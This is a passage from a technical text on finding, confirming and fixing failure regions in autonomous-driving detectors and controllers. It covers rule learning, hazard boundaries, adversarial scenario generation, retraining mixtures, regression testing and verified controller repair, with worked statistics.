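1. Describe a driving situation in Scenic, the scenario language introduced earlier, and generate 950 images, keeping the parameters of each.
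2. Run the detector and mark each image as correct or incorrect.
3. Find rules about the parameters that separate the two sets.
4. Test the rules on another 950 images.
5. Add the rules for incorrect images to the Scenic program, generate 500 new images with each and count the errors.

Kim and colleagues compared two ways of finding rules. A decision tree splits the images with a question such as "Is the car more than 11 metres away?" and then splits each part again. Each path through the tree is a rule. The anchor method starts from one image and looks for a few conditions that almost guarantee the same result, whatever the other parameters are. They also ran both methods with extra information about which neurons in the detector were active, which gave four sets of rules for each situation.

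In the main example, a car juts out over a traffic island 5 to 20 metres from the camera. The detector was correct in 65.3% of all the images, and in 89.4% of those that met the best rule for success. That rule was a limit on the car's map coordinate, which at this spot meant the car was more than about 11 metres away.

The rule identified a part of the situation in which the detector worked better. Across the whole situation, the detector was still correct in only 65.3% of images. Such a rule could help developers decide where to rely on the detector, but it doesn't improve the detector itself.

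The rule that best described the failures required the car to be within 8.84 metres, past a certain map coordinate and of one particular model. The detector was wrong in 34.7% of the original images, but in 87.2% of the new images that met the rule. It therefore did worse on nearby cars, which are usually the most urgent to detect.

The results varied across the four situations:

| Situation | Correct, all images | Correct, success rule | Incorrect, all images | Incorrect, failure rule |
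|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car over a traffic island | 65.3% | 89.4% | 34.7% | 87.2% |
| One car hides another at a junction | 72.3% | 82.3% | 27.7% | 44.9% |
| Three cars merge in sun glare | 61.7% | 79.4% | 38.3% | 83.4% |
| One car cuts in, another crosses the centre line | 89.6% | 96.2% | 10.4% | 57.3% |

Each rule's figure is the best of the four sets. For the success rules, Kim and colleagues chose the best rule using the same test images they measured it on, so those figures are probably a little high. The failure figures are more convincing because they come from new images.

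However, some failure rules describe very small regions. The rule for the last situation specifies the models of three cars and limits three colour values. If models and colours were chosen at random, about one scene in 180,000 would meet it. Kim and colleagues report that the rule covers 87% of the feature space, but that figure must measure something other than the share of scenes. Their failure rules also caught few of the errors in the ordinary test images, and sometimes none, so rules this precise leave most failures unexplained.

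The junction result shows that rules can't include a cause of failure that the parameters leave out. The game added pedestrians that the Scenic program had not requested, and the detector often mistook them for cars. The game didn't report these pedestrians, so no rule could include them.

The rules also depend on what counts as an error. An image was correct if its F1 score was above 0.8, where

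$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{correct boxes}}{2 \times \text{correct boxes} + \text{false boxes} + \text{missed cars}}$$

With one car in the scene, a single false box gives a score of 0.67, so the image counts as incorrect. With four cars, missing one gives 0.86, so the image counts as correct even if the missed car is the one cutting in. A developer worried about that car would need a different score and would probably get different rules.

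Real photographs have no parameters from which a program could build a rule, so Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2022), in *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events*, recreate the errors in a simulator. Their method, SEDE, takes each of HUDD's groups of real error images and uses an evolutionary search to find simulator settings that produce similar images. The search favours variety, because otherwise every generated face might happen to have blue eyes and the rule would wrongly include eye colour.

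SEDE then generates similar images, some that cause errors and some that don't, and a rule-learning program finds the settings that separate them. A rule might be that the driver's head is turned more than 60 degrees and the light comes from an angle above 45 degrees, which leaves the eyes barely visible and in shadow. HUDD's groups contain only errors, so an engineer might notice the turned head and overlook the light. In tests on three networks for monitoring drivers, Fahmy and colleagues found that accuracy fell by up to 80% in the regions SEDE described.

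### Locating the edge of a region

A rule such as "within 8.84 metres" sets a sharp boundary, but failure rates often change gradually. In *Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search*, Sharifi, Shin and colleagues (2023) define the boundary by probability. They choose a threshold, such as 10%, and look for points around which that share of simulated runs breaks a safety requirement.

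Each point combines a scenario with a sequence of detector outputs. The search generates these outputs without running a real detector, for example a false car that moves across the image. It can therefore find which errors would be dangerous in which scenarios, whatever detector the car uses. Developers can keep the boundary when they retrain the detector, as long as the rest of the car stays the same.

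The search estimates the failure rate around a point from the simulations it has already run nearby, and calculates a 95% confidence interval from $L$ to $U$. The point's score is

$$\frac{\max(|U - p|,\ |L - p|)}{\max(p,\ 1 - p)}$$

where $p$ is the threshold. A low score means that the point is probably near the boundary. Suppose the threshold is 10% and 10 of 100 nearby runs fail. The interval is 5.5% to 17.4% and the score is 0.08. If only one of ten nearby runs fails, the estimated rate is the same, but the interval is 1.8% to 40.4% and the score is 0.34. The search thus gives better scores to points with more evidence around them.

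Sharifi and colleagues evolve two populations, one of scenarios and one of detector outputs, and test members of each together with members of the other. They applied the method to the Pylot driving software in the CARLA simulator, requiring the car to stay at least 1.5 metres from the vehicle in front. With 1,300 simulations per search, the method found more distinct points near the boundary than random search or an ordinary evolutionary search, and found them faster.

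Those points describe the boundary only roughly. Each has 29 parameters, and even two values per parameter would give more than 500 million combinations. Some of the dangerous detector outputs may also never occur in practice. Sharifi and colleagues argue that this is harmless because a monitor will never encounter them, but the search still uses up simulations on them.

The edge is much easier to measure along one parameter. Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, vary a single factor, such as the width of the space between two parked cars, and plot two curves for each driving system. Commitment is the probability that the system tries to pass. Competence is the probability that it passes without touching anything. They usually fit each curve with

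$$P(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(x - x^*)}}$$

where $x$ is the width, $\beta$ sets how steep the curve is and $x^*$ is the boundary, the width at which the probability is one half. Together, the two curves form a failure-boundary profile.

They narrowed the space from 3.64 metres to nothing in 12 steps, with three runs at each width. The car is 1.84 metres wide, and they counted any space below 2.30 metres as blocked, to leave room for the mirrors and a safety margin. The results for five learned driving systems were:

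| System | Usually tries to pass from | Usually passes cleanly from | Stops when blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFv6 | 2.82 m | 2.84 m | 12 of 12 runs |
| TF++ | 2.67 m | 2.79 m | 12 of 12 |
| HiP-AD | 2.19 m | 2.51 m | 11 of 12 |
| BridgeDrive | Every width | 2.90 m | 0 of 12 |
| SimLingo | Every width | 3.38 m | 0 of 12 |

The dangerous widths are those at which a system tries to pass but usually fails to pass cleanly. This range spans only 2 centimetres for TFv6 and 32 centimetres for HiP-AD, while SimLingo tries to pass at every width below 3.38 metres. A list of collisions would not show this difference, and neither would CARLA's usual driving score, which rewards progress along the route. At the blocked widths, SimLingo had the highest average score, 52.2, although it drove into the parked cars every time. The systems that always stopped scored about 40.

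The boundaries are uncertain because there were only three runs per width. The 95% interval for TFv6's commitment boundary is 2.59 to 3.06 metres. Runs with the same settings sometimes had different outcomes, so a single run at each width could have put the boundary in the wrong place.

A boundary also applies only while everything else stays the same. SimLingo passed cleanly through gaps as narrow as 2.44 metres between a vending machine and street barriers, but needed 3.38 metres between parked cars, so a rule based on width alone would be wrong for one of the two. In another test, a vending machine and two bins stood progressively further into the road. TFv6 did not attempt to pass in 20 of 36 runs, including some in which nothing blocked its lane, but it passed every time when the objects stood furthest out. Bulat and colleagues conclude that it was reacting to the clutter rather than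 to the available space.

### Testing whether a region is real

When a program tests thousands of possible slices, some will look bad by chance. Suppose it tests 1,000 slices in which the detector fails no more often than elsewhere, and flags any slice with a result so bad that chance alone would produce it less than 5% of the time. It will flag about 50 slices, all of them false findings. The six features of the stop-sign example at the start already give 1,728 combinations, enough for about 86 false findings.

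Real weaknesses can get lost among false findings. If the data contain 20 weak slices and the test detects 80% of them, the program flags 16 correctly. If it also flags 50 slices that are not weak, about three-quarters of its findings are wrong.

The false findings may also look serious. If the detector fails on 10% of images everywhere and each slice has 50 images, about 25 of the 1,000 harmless slices will show a failure rate of at least 20%. Rechecking one of these slices on the same images will give the same rate, because the program picked the slice for its failures on those images.

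Developers therefore need to retest each flagged slice on images that were not used to find it. Retesting the 66 flagged slices, again at the 5% level, would keep about 13 of the 16 real weaknesses and two or three of the 50 false ones. Developers could instead use a much stricter threshold from the start. Testing 1,000 slices at the 0.005% level gives only a 5% chance of any false finding, but it also misses many real weaknesses unless each slice has a lot of images.

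New samples are easy to generate in simulation, so a developer can use them to check a suspected failure region. If braking appears to fail in 12% of runs in the region, compared with 1% elsewhere, the developer could run 50 new scenarios from it and accept it as a failure region if at least three fail. A region with a true failure rate of 12% would pass this test about 95% of the time, and one with a rate of 1% would pass about 1.4% of the time.

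The developer should also test each part of the description. For "low sun and pale clothing", this means running new scenarios with low sun and dark clothing, and others with high sun and pale clothing. If the failure rate stays high with dark clothing, "pale clothing" does not belong in the description. Johnson and colleagues similarly suggest that tools for finding slices should show people examples that contradict their description as well as examples that support it.

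Recorded data need more care because successive frames from one drive are nearly identical, so 50 frames of the same pedestrian provide little more evidence than one. Developers should set aside whole drives for the check, not individual frames. They also have to wait until enough matching cases have been recorded, because new simulated runs can only confirm that a region exists in the simulator.

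## Turning failures into training data

A developer who has confirmed a failure region, such as "sun below ten degrees and ahead of the car", can start retraining. The work usually has five steps:

1. Generate cases from the region in simulation, or pick out matching frames from recordings.
2. Label them. A detector needs the correct box around each object. A driving policy needs the right action, which is hard to find for a situation that ended in a crash.
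3. Mix the new cases with old data, because training on new cases alone can cause forgetting, a loss of performance on old ones.
4. Train the component on the mixture.
5. Search the new version for failures again.

Mixing new images into the old training data changes how much weight each condition gets. Suppose low-sun images make up 0.5% of the old data, and new low-sun images make up 10% of the mixture. Low-sun images then supply 0.9 × 0.005 + 0.1 = 10.45% of the terms in the average training loss, about 21 times their earlier share.

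### One car reported as three

Fremont and colleagues followed these steps with the SqueezeDet detector, which they had trained on 4,000 images from a video game. One test image showed a single car from behind at a slight angle, and the detector reported three cars.

To find out why, they wrote nine variations of the scene in Scenic, each of which kept most features fixed and changed the rest. They generated 150 images from each and measured precision, the share of reported boxes that match a real car. For the original image it was 33.3%. These are six of the nine results:

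| What varied | Precision |
|---|---|
| Model and colour of the car | 80.3% |
| Position and viewing angle | 67.5% |
| Small shifts in position, heading and colour | 62.8% |
| Position, with the same viewing angle | 58.9% |
| Position, with the car still close | 53.1% |
| Background only | 50.5% |

If changing a feature raises precision a lot, that feature probably contributed to the error. The car's model and colour mattered most and the background least. Precision also stayed low whenever the car was close to the camera, and the car's model made little difference at that distance. Fremont and colleagues therefore described the failure as "a car close to the camera", with or without the slight viewing angle, and let the car's model vary.

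They then replaced 400 of the 4,000 training images and retrained the detector. The test used 400 general images. Recall is the share of real cars that the detector found.

| Replacement images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.9% | 92.7% |
| Altered copies of the failed image | 78.7% | 92.1% |
| Close cars | 87.4% | 91.6% |
| Close cars at a slight angle | 84.0% | 92.1% |

The altered copies were cropped, flipped or blurred versions of the one failed image. They made the detector worse, probably because it overfitted to one car on one road, and they also replaced 400 images that were more varied. The close-up images all showed a car at short distance, but the cars, colours, backgrounds and angles differed. Restricting the angle as well gave a smaller gain, perhaps because those images were also too similar.

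In the best result, the share of false boxes fell from 17.1% to 12.6%, but the share of missed cars rose from 7.3% to 8.4%, and a missed car can be more dangerous than a false box. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since precision typically varied by two to six points between training runs in another experiment in the same work.

The original 5,000 images in that experiment came from driving around the game at random, and the detector placed boxes poorly when one car partly hid another. Fremont and colleagues replaced 5% of the images with scenes of overlapping cars. Averaged over eight training runs, precision on overlapping cars rose from 62.8% to 68.9%, while precision on the original kind of image stayed at about 73%.

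### Choosing which errors to add

*Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* (Dreossi et al., 2018) describes a program that generates images a network gets wrong, called counterexamples, and adds them to the network's training set. Standard augmentation instead adds transformed copies of existing training images, whether or not the network has trouble with them. Adding counterexamples worked better in the paper's tests.

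A search can produce far more errors than a developer wants to train on. *VERIFAI* (2019), a software toolkit that includes the method, records the errors in a table and offers three ways to get training images from it. The developer can pick entries at random, which preserves variety, or the entries most similar to one another, which concentrates on one weakness. The third way uses principal component analysis to find the directions in which the errors vary most, then generates new images along them. For example, if the detector's errors range from near, bright cars to distant, dark ones, the new images could show cases in between.

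The search method also affects the choice. Evenly spread samples give a varied set of errors, while a search that learns from earlier results quickly finds many similar ones.

The 2018 experiments used only simulated images, so the training images, test images and counterexamples all came from the same source. This makes the comparison fair but leaves open how much the method helps with real photographs. The counterexamples were also just images the network got wrong, whether or not the error would have made the vehicle fail. Dreossi and colleagues suggested using failures of the whole vehicle in later work, which would avoid adding images of harmless errors to the training set.

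### Training against traffic that adapts

Old failures become less useful as a driving policy improves, so closed-loop adversarial training generates new dangerous scenarios while the policy is learning. *CAT* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2023) presents a version that researchers still use for comparison in 2026.

CAT starts from a recording of real traffic and changes the path of another vehicle. A model that predicts traffic proposes possible paths, and the method chooses the one with the highest value of

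$$P(\text{other car's path}) \times P(\text{policy's path} \mid \text{other car's path}) \times P(\text{collision} \mid \text{both paths})$$

The first factor keeps the other car's behaviour plausible, and the second reflects how the current policy drives. Suppose a late cut-in has a probability of 5% and would cause a collision 40% of the time, while sudden braking has a probability of 10% and would cause one 10% of the time. The products are 0.02 and 0.01, so the method selects the cut-in. Suppose the policy then learns to leave more room, and cut-ins cause collisions only 10% of the time. The product for the cut-in falls to 0.005, so the method switches to sudden braking.

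Zhang and colleagues tested CAT on hundreds of recorded scenarios in a driving simulator. The policy became safer on scenarios kept out of training, both in the recorded traffic and in the dangerous versions.

In this kind of training the policy usually learns by reinforcement, with a reward for progress along its route and a penalty for a crash, so nobody has to label the right action. *PCASim* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) alternates between training the hostile vehicle and training the driving policy. It trains the hostile vehicle, freezes it, trains the driving policy against it and adds the successful escapes to its scenario library.

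### Leaving out crashes that no driver could avoid

A generator that searches only for collisions will sometimes produce one that the policy cannot prevent, such as a car in the next lane driving straight into the side of the policy's vehicle. Every action then leads to the same penalty, so the policy can't learn which action is better. It may become overly cautious everywhere.

Mei, Nie and colleagues address this in *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) with a method called AlignADV. They test each generated scenario with a rule-based driver that knows exactly where every other vehicle will go. If this driver completes at least 85% of the route without a collision, the scenario counts as solvable. They then train the path generator on pairs of paths, usually one solvable and one not, to prefer the solvable one. This reduced the share of unsolvable scenarios from about 4% to 0.13%. The scenarios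 stayed about as dangerous, with vehicles coming within 0.58 seconds of a collision on average.

Whether a scenario counts as solvable depends on what the rule-based driver can do. It can brake, or accelerate away from a car behind, but it only steers along its lane. A scenario that a driver could escape only by swerving would probably count as unsolvable, so the policy would get less practice at swerving.

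The second part of AlignADV chooses which scenarios to train on. A neural network predicts the current policy's chance of success, $\hat{p}$, in each scenario without simulating it. Its inputs include the policy's actions in 149 standard situations and its planned actions in situations that an earlier version met in the same scenario. The method then gives each scenario a weight of

$$w = 1 - \hat{p}$$

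A scenario with a predicted success rate of 40% gets a weight of 0.6, so the policy trains on it six times as often as on one with a rate of 90%. The method updates these predictions every 25,000 simulation steps.

Without the first part, the policy would keep training on crashes that it can't avoid, because an unsolvable scenario has a success rate of zero and so gets the highest possible weight.

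Mei and colleagues used 382 recorded scenarios for training and 98 others for testing:

| Training method | Crash rate, normal traffic | Crash rate, adversarial traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 18.65% | 40.31% |
| CAT | 15.95% | 35.77% |
| Solvable scenarios, chosen at random | 14.79% | 33.27% |
| Solvable scenarios, chosen by predicted failure | 11.80% | 31.37% |

Removing unsolvable scenarios accounts for only part of the improvement. In normal traffic, it lowered the crash rate by 1.2 points compared with CAT, which is within the variation between training runs. Choosing scenarios by predicted failure lowered the crash rate by another three points. Choosing them by the policy's past results gave a crash rate of 14.85%, no better than choosing at random, which suggests that the predictions were more useful than the training history.

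The full method also needed 40.6% fewer training steps than CAT to bring the crash rate in normal traffic below 16%. This figure excludes the simulations needed beforehand to train the predictor. The final policy still crashed in almost a third of adversarial scenarios.

### Raising the difficulty in stages

*Evaluation as Evolution* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) controls the difficulty with a single setting. The method uses a model of realistic traffic and picks out the few vehicles whose movements matter most to the outcome. It steers those vehicles towards a collision and leaves the others to drive normally. A low setting keeps the traffic close to normal, and a higher one allows more aggressive manoeuvres by several vehicles together. The plan is to start low and raise the setting as the policy improves.

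The method found more failures than the others tested. On nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings, it produced collisions in 60.29% of scenarios, 9.01 percentage points more than the next-best method. On nuPlan, another collection, it produced collisions in 78.57% of scenarios, 21.43 points more than the only other method tested there.

Guo and colleagues then used the generated scenarios to improve a driving policy. On the scenes used for tuning, the policy's failures fell to zero at the lower of two difficulty settings and by 42.84% at the higher. On separate test scenes, they fell by between 30% and 37.5%. The test figures better indicate how the policy would perform in new situations, but they may be based on few failures, since a drop from eight to five would be 37.5%.

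The policy was also a rule-based lane follower, so the experiment gives little evidence about retraining a neural network. Guo and colleagues report that the policy manoeuvred harder on the tuning scenes and drove more cautiously on the test scenes. These results are hard to judge because one of the reported falls in average acceleration is more than 100%.

### How much of the training data should be dangerous

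In *RiskStage*, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested different proportions of dangerous data on three neural networks that plan a car's path from camera images. They reconstructed recorded streets in three dimensions, inserted another car and generated the matching camera views. They kept a scenario only if the recorded driver would have crashed but could have avoided the collision.

The recorded driver's path now led to a crash, so it could no longer serve as the label. A program chose a new label from the recorded path, slower car-following paths and avoidance manoeuvres. It rejected paths that hit something, left the road or required unrealistic acceleration. Among the rest, it first avoided switching plans from one moment to the next, then preferred paths with more clearance.

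Xie and colleagues trained each network further on five mixtures and tested it in two ways. In the open-loop test, the network planned three seconds ahead from fixed images, and a program checked whether the path would hit anyone. In the closed-loop test, the network drove a simulated car, so each decision affected the next images. The closed-loop score is the share of the route completed multiplied by a measure of safety and comfort.

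| Dangerous share | UniAD, open-loop collisions | VAD, open-loop collisions | DiffusionDrive, open-loop collisions | UniAD, closed-loop score | VAD, closed-loop score | DiffusionDrive, closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 19.28% | 21.37% | 19.08% | 0.331 | 0.185 | 0.297 |
| 25% | 17.62% | 20.02% | 17.87% | 0.413 | 0.221 | 0.306 |
| 50% | 18.06% | 20.02% | 17.75% | 0.377 | 0.245 | 0.348 |
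| 75% | 17.01% | 19.84% | 17.18% | 0.238 | 0.220 | 0.295 |
| 100% | 16.94% | 19.53% | 16.71% | 0.304 | 0.214 | 0.295 |

The open-loop collisions are from the dangerous test scenarios. All three networks had the fewest of these collisions with the 100% mixture, but drove best in the closed-loop test with 25% or 50%. A developer who looked only at the open-loop results would have chosen the wrong mixture for driving.

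The percentages overstate how much of the data was dangerous. Xie and colleagues could make dangerous versions of only 549 of the 700 training scenes, and filled the rest of the "100%" mixture with ordinary ones. Dangerous scenes therefore made up about 78% of that mixture, and about 20% and 39% of the 25% and 50% mixtures.

The best proportion is also uncertain. Each network had one training run per mixture, and the closed-loop test had only ten scenarios, so one completed route could change the score by up to 0.1. UniAD scored lower at 75% than at 100%, which suggests that chance had a large effect. UniAD also exceeded the limits on acceleration and turning more often as the share of dangerous data rose, which may explain some of its decline. VAD's comfort score stayed perfect throughout, so abrupt driving can't explain the results for all three networks.

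Other successful experiments used smaller shares, such as 5% and 10% for the Scenic detector and 20% for the robot arm described earlier. The tasks differed, so these results don't establish one correct share. Developers can use closed-loop tests to choose it.

### Targeting the cause of a failure

Dawson and colleagues' argument for varied failures, described earlier, depends on the variety covering the system's actual weaknesses. Do, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue in *SPHINX* that diverse scenarios alone may miss these weaknesses. For example, a policy may collide in one scenario because it detects another car too late, and in a second because it detects the car in time but keeps accelerating. A search that records only the collisions can't distinguish these failures, and training on more examples of the first won't necessarily fix the second.

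SPHINX therefore looks for the cause before generating new scenarios:

1. It records which parts of the image influenced the policy, how uncertain the policy was and how abruptly its commands changed.
2. It picks out the moments when these signs suggest trouble.
3. A model that can interpret both images and text describes what went wrong.
4. A language model turns this description into new scenarios, and the program rejects any that the simulator cannot run or that break the laws of physics or traffic rules.
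5. The policy trains on the accepted scenarios together with its original data.

In one example, a car approached on the wrong side of the road, and the policy held the accelerator down until the last moment, then braked fully. The diagnosis listed four problems: the policy did not slow down on the approach, paid too little attention to the other car, hesitated over which way to go and failed to treat the car as a reason to take evasive action. Each problem led to different training data. For the first, SPHINX kept the same junction and rewarded early braking. For the second, it kept the oncoming car and changed the background. After retraining, the policy released the accelerator and braked steadily at about 40% while the car was still approaching.

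Do and colleagues compared SPHINX with two other generators that use language models, ChatScene and LLM-Attacker. Before retraining, four driving networks completed an average of 22% to 37% of the difficult test scenarios without a violation. The figures were 42% to 54% after retraining with ChatScene, 58% to 70% with LLM-Attacker and 86% to 93% with SPHINX.

These results are weaker evidence for the argument than they appear. The test set combined scenarios made by all three methods, including SPHINX, and Do and colleagues do not say that they kept those scenarios out of training. They also did not test SPHINX with only the diagnosis removed, so other differences between the methods could explain the gap. The Scenic experiment supports the idea more directly, because images that shared a likely cause of the error helped, while copies of the error did not.

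### Redesigning the controller instead

Retraining may not remove a perception error, for example when glare hides the lane markings from the camera. In *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Perception Models and Control*, Ghosh, Pant and colleagues (2021) leave the perception system unchanged and redesign the controller to tolerate its errors.

They use a simple model of the perception system that gives a range of possible outputs for each true situation. If the car is 0.2 metres from the lane centre, for example, the model might say that the system could report anything from 0 to 0.5 metres. The method then repeats these steps:

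1. Find controller settings that keep the car safe for every output the simple model allows.
2. Search the full simulator, with the real perception system, for a run in which this controller fails.
3. If there is one, widen the simple model to include the errors from that run, and design the controller again.
4. Stop when a set number of searches finds no failure.

Suppose a car must stay within 0.8 metres of the lane centre. A controller that keeps the reported distance below 0.5 metres is safe if that distance is accurate. If counterexamples show that the reported distance can be 0.4 metres too low, the true distance could reach 0.9 metres. Keeping the reported distance below 0.4 metres would make the car safe again.

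Ghosh and colleagues applied the method to simulated lane keeping and automatic braking. In their experience, it improves safety with much less data than retraining perception requires. It also leaves the detector's results on old cases unchanged. But an expert has to supply the form of the simple model and a description of how the car moves. A search that finds no failure doesn't prove there are none. A controller that allows for large errors may also drive too cautiously in conditions where perception works well. If the detector never reports a pedestrian, the controller won't brake for that pedestrian, whatever its settings.

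### Dividing a region between training and test data

Developers need cases from the failure region both to retrain the component and to test it afterwards. Splitting the cases at random usually puts near-copies in both the training and test sets. Suppose a search finds 200 failures, ten variations at each of 20 junctions, and the developer randomly assigns each one to training (80% chance) or testing (20% chance). For a given test case, the chance that none of the other nine variations at its junction is in the training set is 0.2⁹, or about one in two million. The component could then do well on the test by memorizing the junctions.

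It is safer to assign whole junctions, 16 to training and four to testing, for the same reason that developers set aside whole drives when they check a region. Xie and colleagues split their data by scene, making their training scenarios from 700 scenes and their test scenarios from 150 others.

Even then, the training and test sets may share features introduced by the program that generated them. In the Scenic experiment with overlapping cars, the same program produced both sets of images, so the result shows only that the detector improved on scenes of that design. A developer can make the test harder by holding back part of the region from training. For low sun, the developer might train on sun elevations of 2 to 10 degrees and test on 0 to 2, or hold back certain streets and kinds of clothing.

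As a further check, Xie and colleagues tested their three networks on scenarios generated by two other methods. With the 100% mixture, the collision rate fell in all six comparisons, although the smallest drop was from 21.33% to 21.25%.

Repeated searches make it harder to keep training and test data separate, because each round adds new failures to the training data. If the search also covers the test junctions, failures found there will eventually end up in training. Developers should therefore divide the junctions, drives or parameter ranges before the first search, and search only the training portion. They also need a third set for decisions such as the proportion of dangerous data, because a test set used for those decisions will give results that are too favourable.

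## Checking that a fix holds

Retraining produces a new version of the component, and its results on the cases it trained on say little about how it will behave elsewhere. Before releasing it, a developer needs to show four things:

1. The failures that the search originally found no longer occur.
2. New cases from the same failure region also pass.
3. Other regions have not become worse.
4. A fresh search finds no failures nearby.

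Rerunning the old failures takes little effort, but one clean rerun can be luck because sensor noise and traffic vary between runs. If the unfixed version collides in 40% of runs of a scenario, it will still pass three runs in a row about 22% of the time, but ten in a row only 0.6% of the time. Ten clean reruns of each old failure are therefore much more convincing than three.

The fresh search should extend past the edge of the old region, because a detector retrained on sun elevations of 2 to 10 degrees might now fail at 12 degrees, or with the sun reflected in a wet road. Finding no failures is informative only if the search is able to find them, which the developer can check by running the same search on the old version. If it almost always finds a failure of the old version within 200 simulations, 2,000 simulations of the new version without a failure are good evidence that the fix holds.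 If it finds one in only half of its attempts, the same result is much weaker evidence.

### The rule of three

The new cases from the region show how often the retrained system could still be failing. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the runs are independent, the probability of $n$ runs without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one for which this probability is 5%:

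$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, a system that passes n runs without a failure probably has a failure rate below about 3/n. The braking system failed in 12% of runs with low sun. If the retrained version passes 60 new low-sun runs, its failure rate there is probably below 5%, which is an improvement. The same rule gives the figure used earlier for pedestrians in low sun, about 300 clean runs to show a rate below 1%. Showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs.

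A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n. With one failure in 300 runs, the failure rate could still be 1.6%. The developer would have needed about 475 runs with only one failure to bring the bound below 1%.

The rule also assumes that the developer tests one version, once. Suppose a team trains ten versions, each with a true failure rate of 1%, and tests each on 300 runs. Each version has a 5% chance of passing them all, so the chance that at least one does is about 40%. The team would then release that version as a success. To guard against this, the team can give the chosen version a final test on new runs.

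### Testing the other regions

Regression testing means rerunning old tests after a change to see whether anything that used to work has stopped working. The overall failure rate is a poor way to check for this, for the same reason that it did not reveal the low-sun weakness.

Running the old and new versions on the same scenarios shows which failures retraining fixed and which it introduced. Suppose that, outside the low-sun region, the old version fails in 20 of 2,000 scenarios and the new one in 22. If both versions fail in only five of the same scenarios, retraining has fixed 15 failures and introduced 17, even though the total rose by only two. If 12 of those 17 occur at night, the developer may have a new failure region and should test it with new night scenarios.

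Detecting small losses takes many runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting that the failure rate in one region has doubled from 1% to 2%, a developer needs about 2,300 separate runs of each version. Testing both versions in 100 regions would take about 460,000 runs. Reusing the same scenarios for both versions can reduce the number, but developers will usually have to accept a coarser test in most regions and concentrate their runs where a failure would do the most harm.

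### Repairing a controller without breaking what works

Forgetting happens because a network uses the same weights in every condition. A training step that improves its outputs in low sun also changes its outputs at night, and the training loss measures any resulting errors only if the data include night images. Mixing in old data reduces forgetting but doesn't guarantee performance in any particular region of operating conditions.

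*Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works* (Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2023) presents ISAR, a method that looks for a controller that fixes as many failing regions as possible while keeping every region that already provably works. ISAR relies on a verifier, a program that tries to prove that every starting point in a region leads to a successful run. A proof means the region is safe, at least for the mathematical model of the vehicle, but a region may still be safe if the verifier finds no proof.

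The method has these steps:

1. Divide the possible starting conditions into small regions and run the verifier on each. Also simulate 100 random starting points per region.
2. Protect the regions that the verifier has proved safe. Put those with at least one failed simulation on a repair list, starting with the region that has the highest average robustness score.
3. Add small random changes to all of the controller's values and simulate again.
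4. Decide whether to keep the changes, using the score below. Reject them if any simulation from a protected region now fails.
5. After up to 100 such attempts, move every region that no longer has a failed simulation to the protected list, and continue with the next one on the repair list.
6. When the repairs end, run the verifier again on all regions.

The score that the method tries to raise is

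$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{s \,\in\, \text{repair}} \rho(s) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{LK}\sum_{s \,\in\, \text{protected}} \log \rho(s)$$

where $\rho(s)$ is the robustness score of the run from starting point $s$, $K$ is the number of samples per region, $L$ is the number of protected regions and $\lambda$ sets the weight of protection. The logarithm discourages changes that bring a protected run close to failure. It is 0 for a robustness score of 1, −2.3 for 0.1 and −4.6 for 0.01. For a failed run, where the logarithm doesn't exist, the method substitutes a large penalty such as −1,000.

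ISAR always accepts a higher score, provided that the protected runs still pass. It accepts a score that is lower by $\Delta$ with probability $e^{-\Delta/\tau}$, where $\tau$ starts at 1 and shrinks by 5% after each attempt. A drop of 0.5 has a 61% chance of acceptance at the start and less than 1% after 45 attempts. This is simulated annealing, one of the optimisers described earlier. (The paper prints the exponent with the opposite sign, probably by mistake, since that would accept every drop.)

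Lu and colleagues tried the method on two simulated tasks. In one, an underwater vehicle had to stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipe for 30 seconds. The other was Mountain Car, the task of rocking a weak car out of a valley. They compared ISAR with the same random search without protection:

| Task and method | Failing regions repaired | Proved regions that lost their proof |
|---|---|---|
| Underwater vehicle, no protection | 730 of 896 | 9 of 141 |
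| Underwater vehicle, ISAR | 730 of 896 | 0 of 141 |
| Mountain Car, no protection | 189 of 523 | 29 of 366 |
| Mountain Car, ISAR | 123 of 523 | 0 of 366 |

Protection did not reduce the number of repaired regions for the underwater vehicle, but it reduced the number in Mountain Car by a third. Unprotected repair also left more Mountain Car regions without a failed simulation, 537 of 900 compared with 490 with protection. A developer who looked only at these totals would have chosen unprotected repair, even though it broke regions that used to work.

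They also tried gradient ascent, which changes the controller's values in the direction that raises the score fastest. At each of three step sizes, it found no change that left every protected run intact, so it repaired nothing.

A region can lose its proof without failing. For the underwater vehicle, the totals imply that none of the nine regions had a failed simulation after the unprotected repair. In Mountain Car, the unprotected repair did real damage, because 29 regions that had shown no failures before it showed some afterwards.

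ISAR's own guarantee also leaves out regions that have no failed simulations but that the verifier can't prove safe. ISAR neither protects nor repairs them. Mountain Car had 11 such regions. ISAR left 400 of the original failing regions unrepaired, but 410 regions had failures at the end. The other ten must have been among those 11, because every region that had been proved safe was still provably safe after the repairs. Protecting every region with no failed simulations, proved safe or not, might have kept those ten from failing, though perhaps ISAR would then have repaired fewer regions.

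"Repaired" is a weaker claim than "proved" because it means only that none of the 100 sampled starting points in the region failed. By the rule of three, that would leave a failure rate of up to 3% within the region, but the true bound is probably higher because the method used the same samples to guide the repair. The number of proved regions for the underwater vehicle rose only from 141 to 173.

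The underwater vehicle's controller was tiny, with two measurements as input and two layers of 32 neurons. Even so, the verifier took an average of 233 seconds per region, or about 130 hours of processor time for all 2,000. A network that processes camera images is far too large for this method to transfer easily. Developers can still use a similar safeguard by keeping a protected set of old cases for each important region and rejecting any retrained version that fails one of them.

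### Comparing simulation with real data

A retrained system that passes every simulated test may have learned to cope only with the simulator. Developers can check this at several points.

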